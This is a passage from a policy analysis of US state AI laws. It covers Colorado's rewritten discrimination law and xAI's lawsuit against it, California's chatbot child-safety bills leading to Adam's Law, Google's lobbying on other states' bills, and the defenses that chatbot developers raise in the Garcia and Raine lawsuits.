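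Consumer and civil-rights groups thought the law was too weak. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights nonprofit, told The Colorado Sun that its enforcement was "very weak" and its exemptions for small businesses and trade secrets too generous. He still considered it as good as he could hope for, given that it grew out of a human-resources software company's model bill. In December 2024, thirteen labor, consumer, civil-rights and other groups urged legislators to keep the law's main protections and strengthen its enforcement, according to Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Coalition of Advocates Calling for Pro-Consumer Updates* (2024).

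Workday, which sells hiring software, also welcomed the law. It congratulated Polis on signing it and hoped other states would follow, though it agreed the law needed improvement. Workday said it had talked to legislators in Connecticut, whose bill influenced Colorado's, but not in Colorado. It may have been endorsing rules it had helped to shape and could easily meet. Even so, its support suggests that a large vendor could accept a duty of care.

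### The delays and xAI's lawsuit

Rodriguez proposed a compromise in April 2025 but dropped it after both businesses and consumer groups complained, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado Officials Seek Delay in AI Regulations Start Date* (2025). In May, Polis, Weiser and four other Democrats, including Denver's mayor, asked legislators for a delay. Legislators met in a special session that August but agreed only to move the law's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

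In March 2026, before any frontier developer had gone to court over the law, Governor Polis released a new proposal. It dropped major requirements for bias audits and detailed mitigation plans and relied on notices to consumers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). His office said industry and consumer advocates broadly supported it.

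xAI sued Weiser on April 9. In xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company argued that the law was too vague, naming "high-risk artificial intelligence system", "algorithmic discrimination" and "historical discrimination" as terms it failed to define adequately. It also argued that Colorado was regulating work done entirely outside the state. xAI had a commercial interest in the outcome. It said that recruiters could use its chatbot, Grok, to screen résumés and mortgage brokers could use it to speed up underwriting, and that each violation carried a $20,000 penalty.

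xAI mainly argued that the law violated its right to free speech. It described building a model as a series of editorial choices about training data, feedback and instructions, and said Colorado would force it to make Grok express the state's views on race. It relied heavily on an exception in the law's definition of discrimination for systems used solely to widen a pool of applicants, customers or participants in order to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. xAI said this exception meant the state was banning discrimination it disliked while permitting discrimination it favored, and that this also violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

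xAI cited Polis and Weiser as witnesses to the law's flaws. But their 2024 letter was about breadth, cost and conflicting state rules, and did not mention compelled speech. The company also wrote that the law applied however unforeseeable a use of AI might be, although the developer's duty of care covered only known or reasonably foreseeable risks. The independent criticism supports xAI's complaint about vague definitions better than its claim about speech.

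The Justice Department (2026) joined the case on xAI's side on April 24, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). It objected to the diversity exception and to requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact, meaning worse outcomes for a protected group. The department sells no AI, but it was part of a federal campaign against state AI laws, so its objection is weak evidence of independent opposition.

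Its second objection also goes beyond drafting. Legislators could have deleted the diversity exception and kept the duty to prevent discrimination, but no rewording of that duty would have satisfied someone who thinks the Constitution forbids a duty to reduce unintended disparities. xAI tied much of its speech argument to the exception, so it is unclear whether deleting the exception would have satisfied the company.

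Weiser agreed to a pause, and on April 27 a magistrate judge ordered him not to enforce the law until the court had ruled on xAI's planned motion for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session, and it bars enforcement for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on the motion. The judge did not rule on xAI's constitutional arguments.

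### What the replacement kept and removed

The Colorado General Assembly passed *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) by large majorities, and Polis signed it on May 14, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026) describes it as the result of several years of negotiation between people who wanted more consumer protection and people worried about its cost.

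| Subject | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that makes a consequential decision or assists in one and could alter its outcome | Technology that processes personal data and has more than a trivial effect on the outcome | Clearer and narrower |
| Developer's duty of care | Reasonable care to protect people from discrimination | None | Removed |
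| Developer's documents for deployers | Uses, data, limitations, and tests and measures against discrimination | Uses, data, known limitations and risks, and instructions for use | Reduced |
| Developer's reports on discrimination | Public summary; notice to the attorney general within 90 days | None | Removed |
| Deployer's duty of care | Reasonable care, a risk-management program and annual impact assessments | None; must keep compliance records for three years | Removed |
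| Notice to consumers | Notice before a decision; main reasons after an adverse one | Notice before a decision, which can be a public posting; description of the system's role within 30 days of an adverse one | Simplified and reduced |
| Human review | Where technically feasible, with exceptions | Where commercially reasonable, by a trained person with power to change the decision | Better defined, with a cost limit |
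| Enforcement | Attorney general only; defense for some violations a company finds and fixes | Attorney general only; usually 60 days to fix a curable violation, until 2030 | More chance to correct violations |
| Lawsuits under other discrimination laws | Left available | Left available, with explicit rules on developers' liability | Clarified |

Several changes address the complaint about vagueness. The definition now excludes databases and calculators without relying on the circular exception. A developer's documentation duties apply only when it has marketed, configured, sold or licensed a system for consequential decisions. A frontier developer that sells a general-purpose model and forbids customers to use it for hiring would therefore probably owe no documents to an employer that did so anyway. This limit is sensible because the developer can hardly test for discrimination in a hiring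 process it knows nothing about.

Legislators could have kept the developer's duty of care for the narrower group of systems, such as programs sold specifically to rank job applicants. Courts routinely apply standards of reasonable care, and xAI did not include that phrase among its examples of undefined terms. Instead, the new law "eliminates the affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination", as the law firm DLA Piper writes in *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Legislators also dropped the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general, which would have produced evidence of discrimination even if no one complained.

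The replacement states that a developer may still be liable under Colorado's existing discrimination laws when a customer uses the developer's system as intended and the system materially influences an unlawful decision. Courts must divide fault between the developer and the deployer. Neither can generally use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other, and complying with the new law is not a defense. A rejected applicant has a clearer route to suing a developer than under SB 24-205, which left claims under other laws unchanged.

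Lawsuits still depend on victims tracing the harm, which Shavell identified as a common obstacle. The new notices partly remove it, because a rejected applicant learns that software played a part in the decision and can ask for the name of the system and its developer. But companies no longer have to complete the assessments that might reveal a pattern across applicants.

### Whether anyone accepted or offered another duty

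The cure test is inconclusive for the companies that could accept the replacement, because legislators clarified the law and removed the duty of care in the same bill.

xAI has not yet shown whether the rewrite satisfies it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), thought the company had to file its motion by June 11. But the order gives xAI 28 days after "final adoption of rulemaking", which more naturally means the attorney general's rules for the new law, due by January 1, 2027. In mid-November the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026) showed no injunction motion, amended complaint or dismissal. The case was still open, and the pause in enforcement extended to the replacement.

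If xAI drops the case, either reading could explain the decision, because the duty xAI opposed is gone. A new challenge would be more informative. The rewrite also removed the diversity exception and the three terms xAI called vague, so an attack on the remaining documentation duties would suggest that xAI objected to more than the defects it stressed in April. A challenge limited to Colorado's power over out-of-state companies would be more consistent with its original complaint, because the rewrite did not clearly resolve that issue.

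The Consumer Technology Association's main request to Polis did poorly on the alternative test. In May 2025, Shapiro (2025), the association's chief executive, asked for a delay until 2027 so that legislators could fix the law. He also backed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and proposed no other enforceable duty against discrimination. Trade groups don't normally set out a full alternative in a letter seeking a delay, but the moratorium would have made it harder for Colorado to adopt one. xAI also proposed no substitute in the opening of its complaint, though a company challenging a law in court has little reason to draft its replacement.

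Polis's March 2026 proposal comes closer to passing. It would have made developers liable when their systems produced discriminatory results in the uses they were designed for, and his office said industry broadly supported it. That is some evidence that businesses in the negotiations would accept being held responsible for discrimination in court, but it does not show which ones, and Shapiro's letter names no member company. The Colorado dispute therefore supports conclusions about xAI and particular trade groups, but not about how Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI viewed the replacement.

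California had a similar dispute over AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions that lawmakers narrowed and then shelved in 2025. Bills stall for many reasons, so the failure alone does not show that opponents wanted no duty at all, or which companies still objected and to what. California's privacy regulator did adopt rules on automated decisions, which begin to apply on the same day as Colorado's new law. DLA Piper notes that these rules cover only technology that substantially replaces human decision-making, and that they do not require developers to give deployers the kind of documentation Colorado still requires.

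## Chatbot safety bills in California and other states

California's chatbot bills are better evidence than Colorado's rewrite of whether companies would accept a well-drafted duty. The legislature passed three such bills in 2025 and 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the strictest because of a specific defect, and a year later he signed one that fixed the defect and still let injured children sue. OpenAI helped negotiate that later bill and then supported it.

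### AB 1064 and the fear of a ban

AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of six kinds of conduct. The bill's text, archived in AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), lists them as encouraging self-harm, violence, drug use or disordered eating; offering unsupervised therapy; encouraging illegal acts; engaging in sexually explicit exchanges; putting a child's beliefs or wishes ahead of accuracy or safety; and pursuing engagement at the expense of the other safeguards. The attorney general could have sought $25,000 for each violation, and an injured child could have sued for actual and punitive damages.

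The bill defined a companion chatbot as one that remembered earlier conversations to personalize later ones, asked emotional questions unprompted, and kept up a dialogue about the user's personal life. A general-purpose assistant could do all three, and legislative staff intended the definition to cover such assistants. Their analysis in the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025) gave the example of the version of ChatGPT that allegedly encouraged Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, before he died by suicide in April 2025.

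CCIA, the trade association linked to Google and Meta, led a coalition that called the bill a ban on general-purpose AI for minors. The coalition argued that no operator could promise that a model was incapable of giving a bad answer. Ordinary weight-loss tips might encourage a user whose eating disorder the model didn't know about. The rule against validating a child's beliefs seemed to require a blunt answer to a seven-year-old who asked whether Santa Claus was real. The coalition said that companies facing large penalties and private lawsuits would shut minors out.

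The central objection was sound. A chatbot that encouraged self-harm in one of every ten million conversations would do so about 100 times in a year with a billion conversations, and its operator could easily foresee that. The bill's test was whether the chatbot could ever misbehave, so a company that had taken every sensible precaution would be treated the same as one that had taken none.

Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025 for essentially this reason. He called the conduct it targeted "abhorrent" but warned that its restrictions might amount to "a total ban" on minors' use of these products, and he promised to work on another bill the next year. He did not sell chatbots, which helps the companies on the independent-objector test, though he had also sided with technology companies when he vetoed SB 1047. Most legislators had supported the bill, which passed 60 to 8 in the Assembly and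 31 to 6 in the Senate, with some Republicans in favor. Bauer-Kahan's supporters could accept that minors would lose access to some products, because they thought companies should not offer a chatbot to children until it was safe.

Senators had narrowed the bill on September 5, according to the floor analysis in the California Legislature's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025). They dropped its limits on training with children's data, its whistleblower protections and its coverage of products other than companion chatbots. The trade groups still opposed the bill, but that hardly counts as failing the cure test, because the amendments left the "not foreseeably capable" standard in place.

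### The milder bill Newsom signed

Newsom instead signed Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243, which requires operators to tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must also maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis lines. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user every three hours to take a break, and they must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

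Several trade groups that had opposed both bills came to favor SB 243 as the alternative, Lima-Strong (2025) reports in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*. By then legislators had removed independent audits from the bill and exempted some video games and smart speakers. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, withdrew its support for SB 243. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies, and California's branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics also withdrew their support. The pediatricians feared that the weakened bill would falsely reassure parents that their children were safe.

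The trade groups' change of mind is therefore hard to interpret as evidence, as Colorado's rewrite was, because legislators clarified the bill and weakened it at the same time. But SB 243 kept its private right of action, so the groups that backed it accepted some exposure to lawsuits, at least over duties that a careful company could meet cheaply. The American Innovators Network, a coalition led by a16z and the start-up investor Y Combinator, instead asked Newsom to veto both bills and warned that SB 243 would invite "speculative lawsuits". TechNet, another trade group, called SB 243 clearer but still had concerns.

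The groups that switched have more trouble passing the like-case test. Adam Kovacevich, head of the Chamber of Progress, wrote that it would be hard to find an AI tool outside AB 1064's definition, yet he called SB 243 "practical, targeted, and workable". SB 243's definition is, if anything, broader. It covers chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs, even if that is not their purpose, while AB 1064's definition, borrowed from a New York law, depends on how the chatbot behaves. *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that tracks such bills, notes that a definition based on conversational capability can also cover general assistants and tutoring tools. Kovacevich could reply that a broad definition matters more when a law imposes a ban than when it requires disclosure. That is a fair answer, but it means his real objection was to the duty rather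 than the definition.

The public opposition to AB 1064 that Lima-Strong describes came from associations and doesn't show what Google, Meta or OpenAI wanted. Google helps fund the Chamber of Progress, so it at least tolerated that group's campaign.

### OpenAI's ballot measure

In early 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, the sponsor of the bill Newsom had vetoed, jointly proposed a California ballot measure on children and chatbots. The measure covered age checks, risk assessments, content restrictions, privacy, audits and enforcement, according to *SB 1119* (2026), a staff analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

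OpenAI passes the alternative test here, at least in form. It proposed a binding law on the same harm, with the audits that legislators had removed from SB 243 after industry lobbying. Its choice of a ballot measure was more questionable, because California's legislature generally cannot change a law that voters have passed unless the measure allows it or voters approve the change. Whoever writes a ballot measure can therefore make its weaknesses hard to correct for years.

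Child-safety and technology-policy groups campaigned against the measure in March with an open letter titled "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California". Children Now, a children's group, said it had "numerous loopholes" and would be hard to enforce. OpenAI and Common Sense Media put the measure on hold. Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks then built on its framework in two parallel bills, SB 1119 and AB 2023, the first of which became law. OpenAI thus supplied a starting point for the law, but its critics and the legislators had months to change it.

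### What Adam's Law requires

Newsom signed SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on September 10, 2026. Most of its requirements take effect on July 1, 2027. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), keeps SB 243's broad definition of a companion chatbot and its suicide protocol for all users, but replaces its short list of protections for minors with a much longer one.

An operator must determine each user's age or treat everyone as a child. Under a separate California law, phones and computers will send apps a signal showing the user's age bracket. When there is no signal, as is often the case in a web browser, the operator must make its own reasonable determination. Eichen and Leong (2026), two lawyers at the firm ZwillGen, explain in *Adam's Law* that under the attorney general's draft rules, a user's own statement of age or a line in the terms of service would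 not be enough.

Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, an operator must assess the risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. An operator that admits children must switch off push notifications and, with some exceptions for older teenagers, the chatbot's memory of past conversations. It must limit each child to one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these settings. The findings in AB 1064 suggest why legislators cared about time and memory. They cited research and company statements indicating that safeguards work less well as conversations grow longer. In March 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum found no pending chatbot bill that set session limits.

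The law's most important provision requires operators to take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of output. These include encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, discouraging a child from confiding in an adult, and flattering the child excessively. If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or connect the child directly with a crisis line.

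| Subject | AB 1064 (vetoed 2025) | SB 243 (signed 2025) | SB 1119 (signed 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Those that remember users, ask unprompted emotional questions and sustain personal dialogue | Those capable of meeting a user's social needs | Same as SB 243 |
| Main duty toward minors | Offer no chatbot foreseeably capable of six kinds of conduct | Disclosure, break reminders and reasonable measures against sexual content | Reasonable measures against 14 kinds of output, plus a crisis protocol and parental controls |
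| Who counts as a minor | Known minors; from 2027, anyone not reasonably determined to be an adult | Known minors | Everyone, unless the operator determines age |
| Time limits | None | None | One hour a session and two hours a day by default |
| Independent audits | None | None | Every two years; first due by 2029 for existing chatbots |
| Public penalties | $25,000 per violation | None specified | Up to $5,000 per affected child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional |
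| Private lawsuits | Actual and punitive damages | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation | Actual damages |

### Whether lawmakers cured the defect or weakened the duty

They did some of both, but they did fix the problem, and they left companies with a substantial duty. AB 1064 prohibited companies from offering children a chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, while SB 1119 requires them to take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from doing so. Under SB 1119, the company in the earlier example, with 100 bad replies in a billion conversations, could defend itself by showing what it had done to prevent them, so it would not need to exclude minors.

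This makes a family's case harder. Parents must show that the company's precautions fell short and that this caused their child actual harm. If the injury is purely emotional, it must amount to serious distress. Parents can sue over the crisis protocol, the default settings or the reasonable-measures duty, but not over a missing audit or risk assessment. The statute also lacks AB 1064's express punitive damages. But it preserves every duty and remedy under other laws, so a company that complies can still be sued for ordinary negligence. This combination of advance rules and liability is close to what Shavell's model recommends.

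Companies won more concessions in the final two months. The version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered on July 1 called for annual audits under rules written by the attorney general, allowed punitive damages, and required operators to notify a linked parent within 12 hours of any substantial risk of a covered harm. A coalition that included CCIA and was led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected to the audits and punitive damages. It also called the ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies too subjective and asked for a list of specific conduct instead. The final law requires audits every two years and includes an exemption until 2032 for companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. It bans disproportionate flattery and more specific behavior, such as claiming a special relationship with the child.

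Some of those changes fixed defects. TechNet had pointed out that SB 243 and the new bill would require two sets of notices to minors in the same conversation, so legislators repealed the older set. Making the audits less frequent is harder to describe as a fix. Attorneys general from 42 states, who had no product to protect, had urged AI companies in December 2025 to submit to independent audits.

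The companies also lost several arguments. TechNet had opposed the time limits, the audits and the new private right of action, and the law contains all three. The coalition had complained that nobody could apply a standard of severe emotional harm to "a reasonable child", and the law kept that phrase too. The trade groups wrote these letters before the final amendments, so they were not judging the law that passed.

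OpenAI's position is clearer. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy, wrote after the legislature passed the bill that OpenAI was "happy to support" it. An endorsement at that stage takes less commitment than one that helps a bill through committee, but O'Leary had negotiated with the bill's authors earlier, and Newsom had not yet signed it. If OpenAI shared the trade groups' fear of a ban in 2025, it dropped its opposition once the ban was removed, even though audits, penalties and private lawsuits remained. This is better evidence for the merits reading than anything in the Colorado dispute.

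### The exemption for companies that bar minors

An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune reporter Forlini that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved" in the negotiations, each with its own points to press. Forlini also writes that Anthropic negotiated its way out of having to comply because it does not allow users under 18. She reports this directly after the spokesperson's account, so the source may be OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic.

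The law's text partly supports the story. In most of the law, "operator" means a company that allows child users after determining their ages. The committee's July summary of the bill contains no such limit, so legislators probably added it during the late negotiations. But the exemption covers any company that keeps children out. Character.AI, a companion service that announced its own ban on minors in 2025, would qualify if it enforced the ban.

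Eichen and Leong explain that a company that excludes minors is not fully exempt, because it must still check ages and publish a description of how it does so. If the attorney general finalizes the draft rules, Anthropic could not rely on its terms of service alone to exclude minors. The age checks address the obvious weakness of such terms, which is that a teenager can lie about being 18.

A good argument for the exemption is that parental controls and two-hour limits have little purpose on a service without children. The exemption also saves Anthropic money, so the cost test can't distinguish principle from self-interest here. Anthropic's acceptance of Adam's Law would be weaker evidence of principle than OpenAI's, because OpenAI admits teenagers and will have to meet all of the law's requirements.

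### Why OpenAI changed course

In 2025 OpenAI warned against state AI laws, and Lehane wrote favorably about congressional proposals for a moratorium on them. A year later the company was helping to write a state AI law. It may have changed its approach because legislators offered it a better bill, because families were suing it, or because it concluded that some law would pass regardless.

The improvements in SB 1119 explain how OpenAI could support it, but not why the company changed course when it did. OpenAI turned to a ballot measure early in 2026, months before legislators settled on the "reasonable measures" text. A defender can answer that OpenAI was proposing the fix itself. But the change extended well beyond chatbots. OpenAI also endorsed a catastrophic-risk bill in Illinois, which improvements to a children's bill in California cannot explain.

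Lawsuits probably influenced OpenAI's position. After Adam Raine's family sued in August 2025, OpenAI announced that parents could link their accounts to a teenager's, switch off the chatbot's memory and receive an alert if the teenager seemed to be in acute distress. Adam's Law requires much the same, so OpenAI had already done part of the work of complying. OpenAI also told Forlini that most teenagers use ChatGPT for specific projects, and if so, a two-hour limit would have little effect on its business. But a company driven mainly by fear of damages would want protection from lawsuits, and this law creates a new way to sue while leaving the existing ones in place. OpenAI may have asked for protection and been refused. Forlini's source described "intense negotiation" but could not disclose which points were the most contentious.

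The likelihood of legislation best explains the timing. In his veto message, Newsom had promised a new bill. The Senate passed its first version of SB 1119 by 39 to 0. In early 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum was tracking 98 chatbot bills in 34 states, introduced by Democrats and Republicans in nearly equal numbers. *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) reports that 11 states had passed chatbot laws by June. Lehane's remark to Politico that California was going to regulate AI anyway is consistent with both this explanation and OpenAI's change of position on other subjects.

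Even if OpenAI expected a law to pass, it could have left the work to the trade groups or held out for enforcement by the attorney general alone. Instead, it supported a law that lets families sue, which one could not have confidently predicted from the selective-responsibility reading. O'Leary said she expected the law to "set the standard for AI youth safety". If OpenAI backs the same duties, including the right to sue, in states where no strong bill is close to passing, expected legislation alone will no longer explain its position.

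### Google and the bills in other states

Outside California, Google has supported bills that require less. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examined chatbot bills from Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All six resembled a law Oregon had just passed and included regular reminders that the chatbot is not human, a suicide protocol and extra rules for minors. They also differed from Oregon's law in similar ways, which suggests some coordination. McQue's article on Google's role in writing chatbot laws followed the Transformer report.

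Five of the six bills exempted chatbots built into another service. Some left enforcement entirely to the attorney general, whereas Oregon lets individuals sue. The bills also limited when a company had to treat a user as a minor. Hawaii's bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty". Arizona's protected only "an account holder who is a minor", so a child using a chatbot without an account might get no protection.

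As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1263* (2026) covered AI that is open to the public and "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction". This definition is based on what a chatbot mainly does, whereas California's is based on what it is capable of. A search engine that also answers personal questions could therefore meet California's definition but not Colorado's.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026), prepared for a Senate committee, would have gone further. It exempted "a feature within another software application, web interface, or computer program" if the feature was not designed for companionship or emotional dependence. Read naturally, this covered an assistant built into an email program, a word processor or a search page, all of which Google offers. It did not cover Google's separate Gemini app, and it expressly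 excluded features of social media platforms, so Meta's chatbot on Instagram would not have qualified. The exemption also applied only to features that were not a "conversational artificial intelligence service", which is what the bill regulated. It might therefore have done very little, like the exemption for calculators in Colorado's discrimination law.

Nothing in the amendment ties it to Google, but Transformer reports that the company backed the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and that its representative suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing. Two Hawaii Senate committee reports, *STAND. COM. REP. NO. 2388* and *STAND. COM. REP. NO. 3078*, list Google by name among those who testified in support. Supporting a bill and suggesting edits to it are ordinary lobbying, however, and do not show that Google wrote the exemptions.

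Google did not answer Transformer's questions about the exemptions or its role in the bills. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill and that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". His group disagreed with parts of the Hawaii bill, arguing that its rules on minors could push companies to adopt intrusive age checks. Another trade group, NetChoice (2026), opposed the whole bill as vague and burdensome. The bill also had support from outside the industry. Both committee reports list Hawaii's education department as a supporter, and the earlier one also lists the state's health department.

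Google passes the alternative test at a low level. The Hawaii bill it supported would have created binding duties on suicide protocols and minors, required annual reports, and let the attorney general seek penalties in court. Unlike Adam's Law, it would not have given a harmed child a right to sue under the statute.

The cost test goes against Google more clearly. Google sells assistants inside dozens of its other products, so it gains more than most companies from an exemption for chatbots built into other products. Some exemption is reasonable, because a tool that tidies up spreadsheets doesn't need to remind users every few hours that it is not human. But that reasoning depends on what the tool does, and being built into another product is a poor guide to that, since a lonely 14-year-old can confide in an assistant on a search page as easily as in a separate app.

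Some states ended up with stricter rules than the early drafts suggested. The summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) keeps the word "primarily" in the definition, but Eichen and Leong report that the final law requires companies to estimate users' ages. In California, Google will also have to follow Adam's Law, whose definition has no general exemption for chatbots inside other products. If Google can run those chatbots there under the stricter rules, it will have a harder time arguing elsewhere that they need an exemption.

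## What developers argue when families sue over chatbot harm

The Hawaii bill that Google supported would have left enforcement to the attorney general, so a family whose child was harmed would have had to rely on ordinary negligence and product-liability law. It therefore matters whether companies accept that this law applies to chatbots, and they have had many chances to say whether they do. A review of court records for NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) found at least 75 lawsuits against AI developers over alleged harm from chatbots, many of them involving children.

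### Who says existing law is enough

The fullest version of this argument is in a16z's liability guide. The firm has a stake in the chatbot cases because it led a 2023 funding round for Character.AI, the companion service in the best-known lawsuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce gave a weaker version when it urged Colorado's governor to veto the discrimination law.

Neither group can speak for a defendant. OpenAI and Google do not appear to have told legislators in their own names that existing law covers chatbot injuries. Both have supported new chatbot statutes, OpenAI in California and Google in Hawaii, which suggests they thought existing law needed some addition. There is therefore little basis for applying the strict form of the courtroom test to either company.

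A company's arguments in these lawsuits can still show whether it follows Shavell's principle, which leaves many ordinary harms to the courts. A company can dispute the facts of one death without violating that principle, but it would violate it by arguing that no family may ever sue over what a chatbot writes.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in 2024, at 14, after a long relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which runs the service, and Google, which she said helped develop it. Her claims included strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*.

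Both companies asked the court to dismiss the case on January 24, 2025. Character Technologies relied mainly on the First Amendment. It wrote that Garcia was complaining of harm from speech and that "the First Amendment bars such attempted regulation via tort law," a passage reproduced in George Mason University's slides on chatbot liability (2026). In case the judge disagreed, the company also argued that product-liability law does not cover a service or "intangible content and ideas" and that Garcia had not identified a legal duty that it owed. In another passage, quoted by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, the company argued that courts consistently dismiss both negligence and product claims over harmful speech, even when the speech allegedly led a minor to suicide.

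A court that accepted the First Amendment argument would protect a careless chatbot company as fully as a careful one. Such a ruling would also make it hard for a16z to maintain that negligence law already applies to AI, and a company it funded told a judge that the Constitution forbids such a claim. Investors do not write their companies' briefs, but legislators who hear that existing law is enough should know that defendants contest this. Garcia gave senators evidence of the dispute in September 2025, when she attached the motion to dismiss as an exhibit to her testimony (Garcia 2025, footnote).

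In its own motion, Google instead said it had no role in Setzer's death. That is a dispute about the facts of one case, and it fits the merits reading.

Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead on May 21, 2025. According to the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University, she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that a chatbot's output is speech, though she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive that output. She also allowed claims over Google's alleged part in developing the service. On product liability, she made a distinction that later defendants have attacked. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she treated the app as a product where the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Under that distinction, designing a chatbot to pass itself off as a real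 person might count as a defect, but an opinion the chatbot expressed would not.

Critics with no commercial stake in chatbots thought the judge got the speech question wrong. The free-speech group FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* called her First Amendment analysis cursory, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) criticized the same part of the ruling. Law professor Eric Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* suggested that early victories like Garcia's might give plaintiffs false hope, or that lawsuits might eventually overwhelm the AI industry. Since independent critics also support the speech defense, it is a serious legal argument, but their agreement is little evidence of why a company would choose that defense.

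Conway's order is one trial judge's preliminary view, and no appeals court resolved the question. A defendant usually cannot appeal immediately when a federal judge refuses to dismiss a case, and Character.AI settled with Setzer's family and several others in January 2026. Character.AI is not a frontier developer, so its choice of defense does not show how OpenAI or Google would behave.

### Raine v. OpenAI

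Adam Raine's parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) accuses the company of defective design and failure to warn users, under both strict product liability and negligence. It adds claims for unfair competition and wrongful death, and a survival action, which lets an estate pursue claims the dead person could have brought.

OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025. The company called Raine's death a tragedy but said it was "not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. A jury could accept or reject these claims without deciding any other family's case.

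OpenAI also blamed Raine for breaking its terms of use. According to Gizmodo, those terms required minors to have a parent's permission and barred all users from using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm or bypassing its safety measures. Misuse is an old defense in product liability cases. OpenAI said that misuse had caused or contributed to the harm "in whole or in part", according to PC Gamer, which cites The Guardian. Under that argument, a jury could reduce damages without rejecting the claim.

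The misuse defense covers more cases for a chatbot than it would for a lawnmower. Almost anyone who comes to harm after discussing suicide with a chatbot will have broken a rule against using it for self-harm, so the rule could defeat the claims of the people most at risk. OpenAI described Adam Raine's use of ChatGPT as "unforeseeable", which is hard to reconcile with having written a rule against it.

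Lawler reports in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites terms of use violations* that OpenAI also invoked Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the federal law that shields online services from liability for content other people provide. This broader defense, which gets less news coverage, would be an awkward fit because ChatGPT writes its own replies. If it succeeded, courts could dismiss many chatbot suits without examining what the company did.

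Companies can defend themselves without such immunity. According to a legal article on Mondaq, courts increasingly separate claims that Section 230 bars from claims about a platform's own design or failure to warn. Defendants can still contest duty, injury and causation. The article uses the example of *De Leon v. DraftKings*, a gambling case in which a New York federal court dismissed claims about an addictive design because state product law required a physical injury.

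OpenAI has since argued that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). This argument would defeat strict liability claims, but a family could still try to prove negligence. In California's coordinated lawsuits over social media and teenagers' mental health, a judge ruled that the platforms were not products but let the negligence claims proceed, finding that neither federal immunity nor the First Amendment barred them. A developer can argue that its chatbot is a service and still accept responsibility for careless design.

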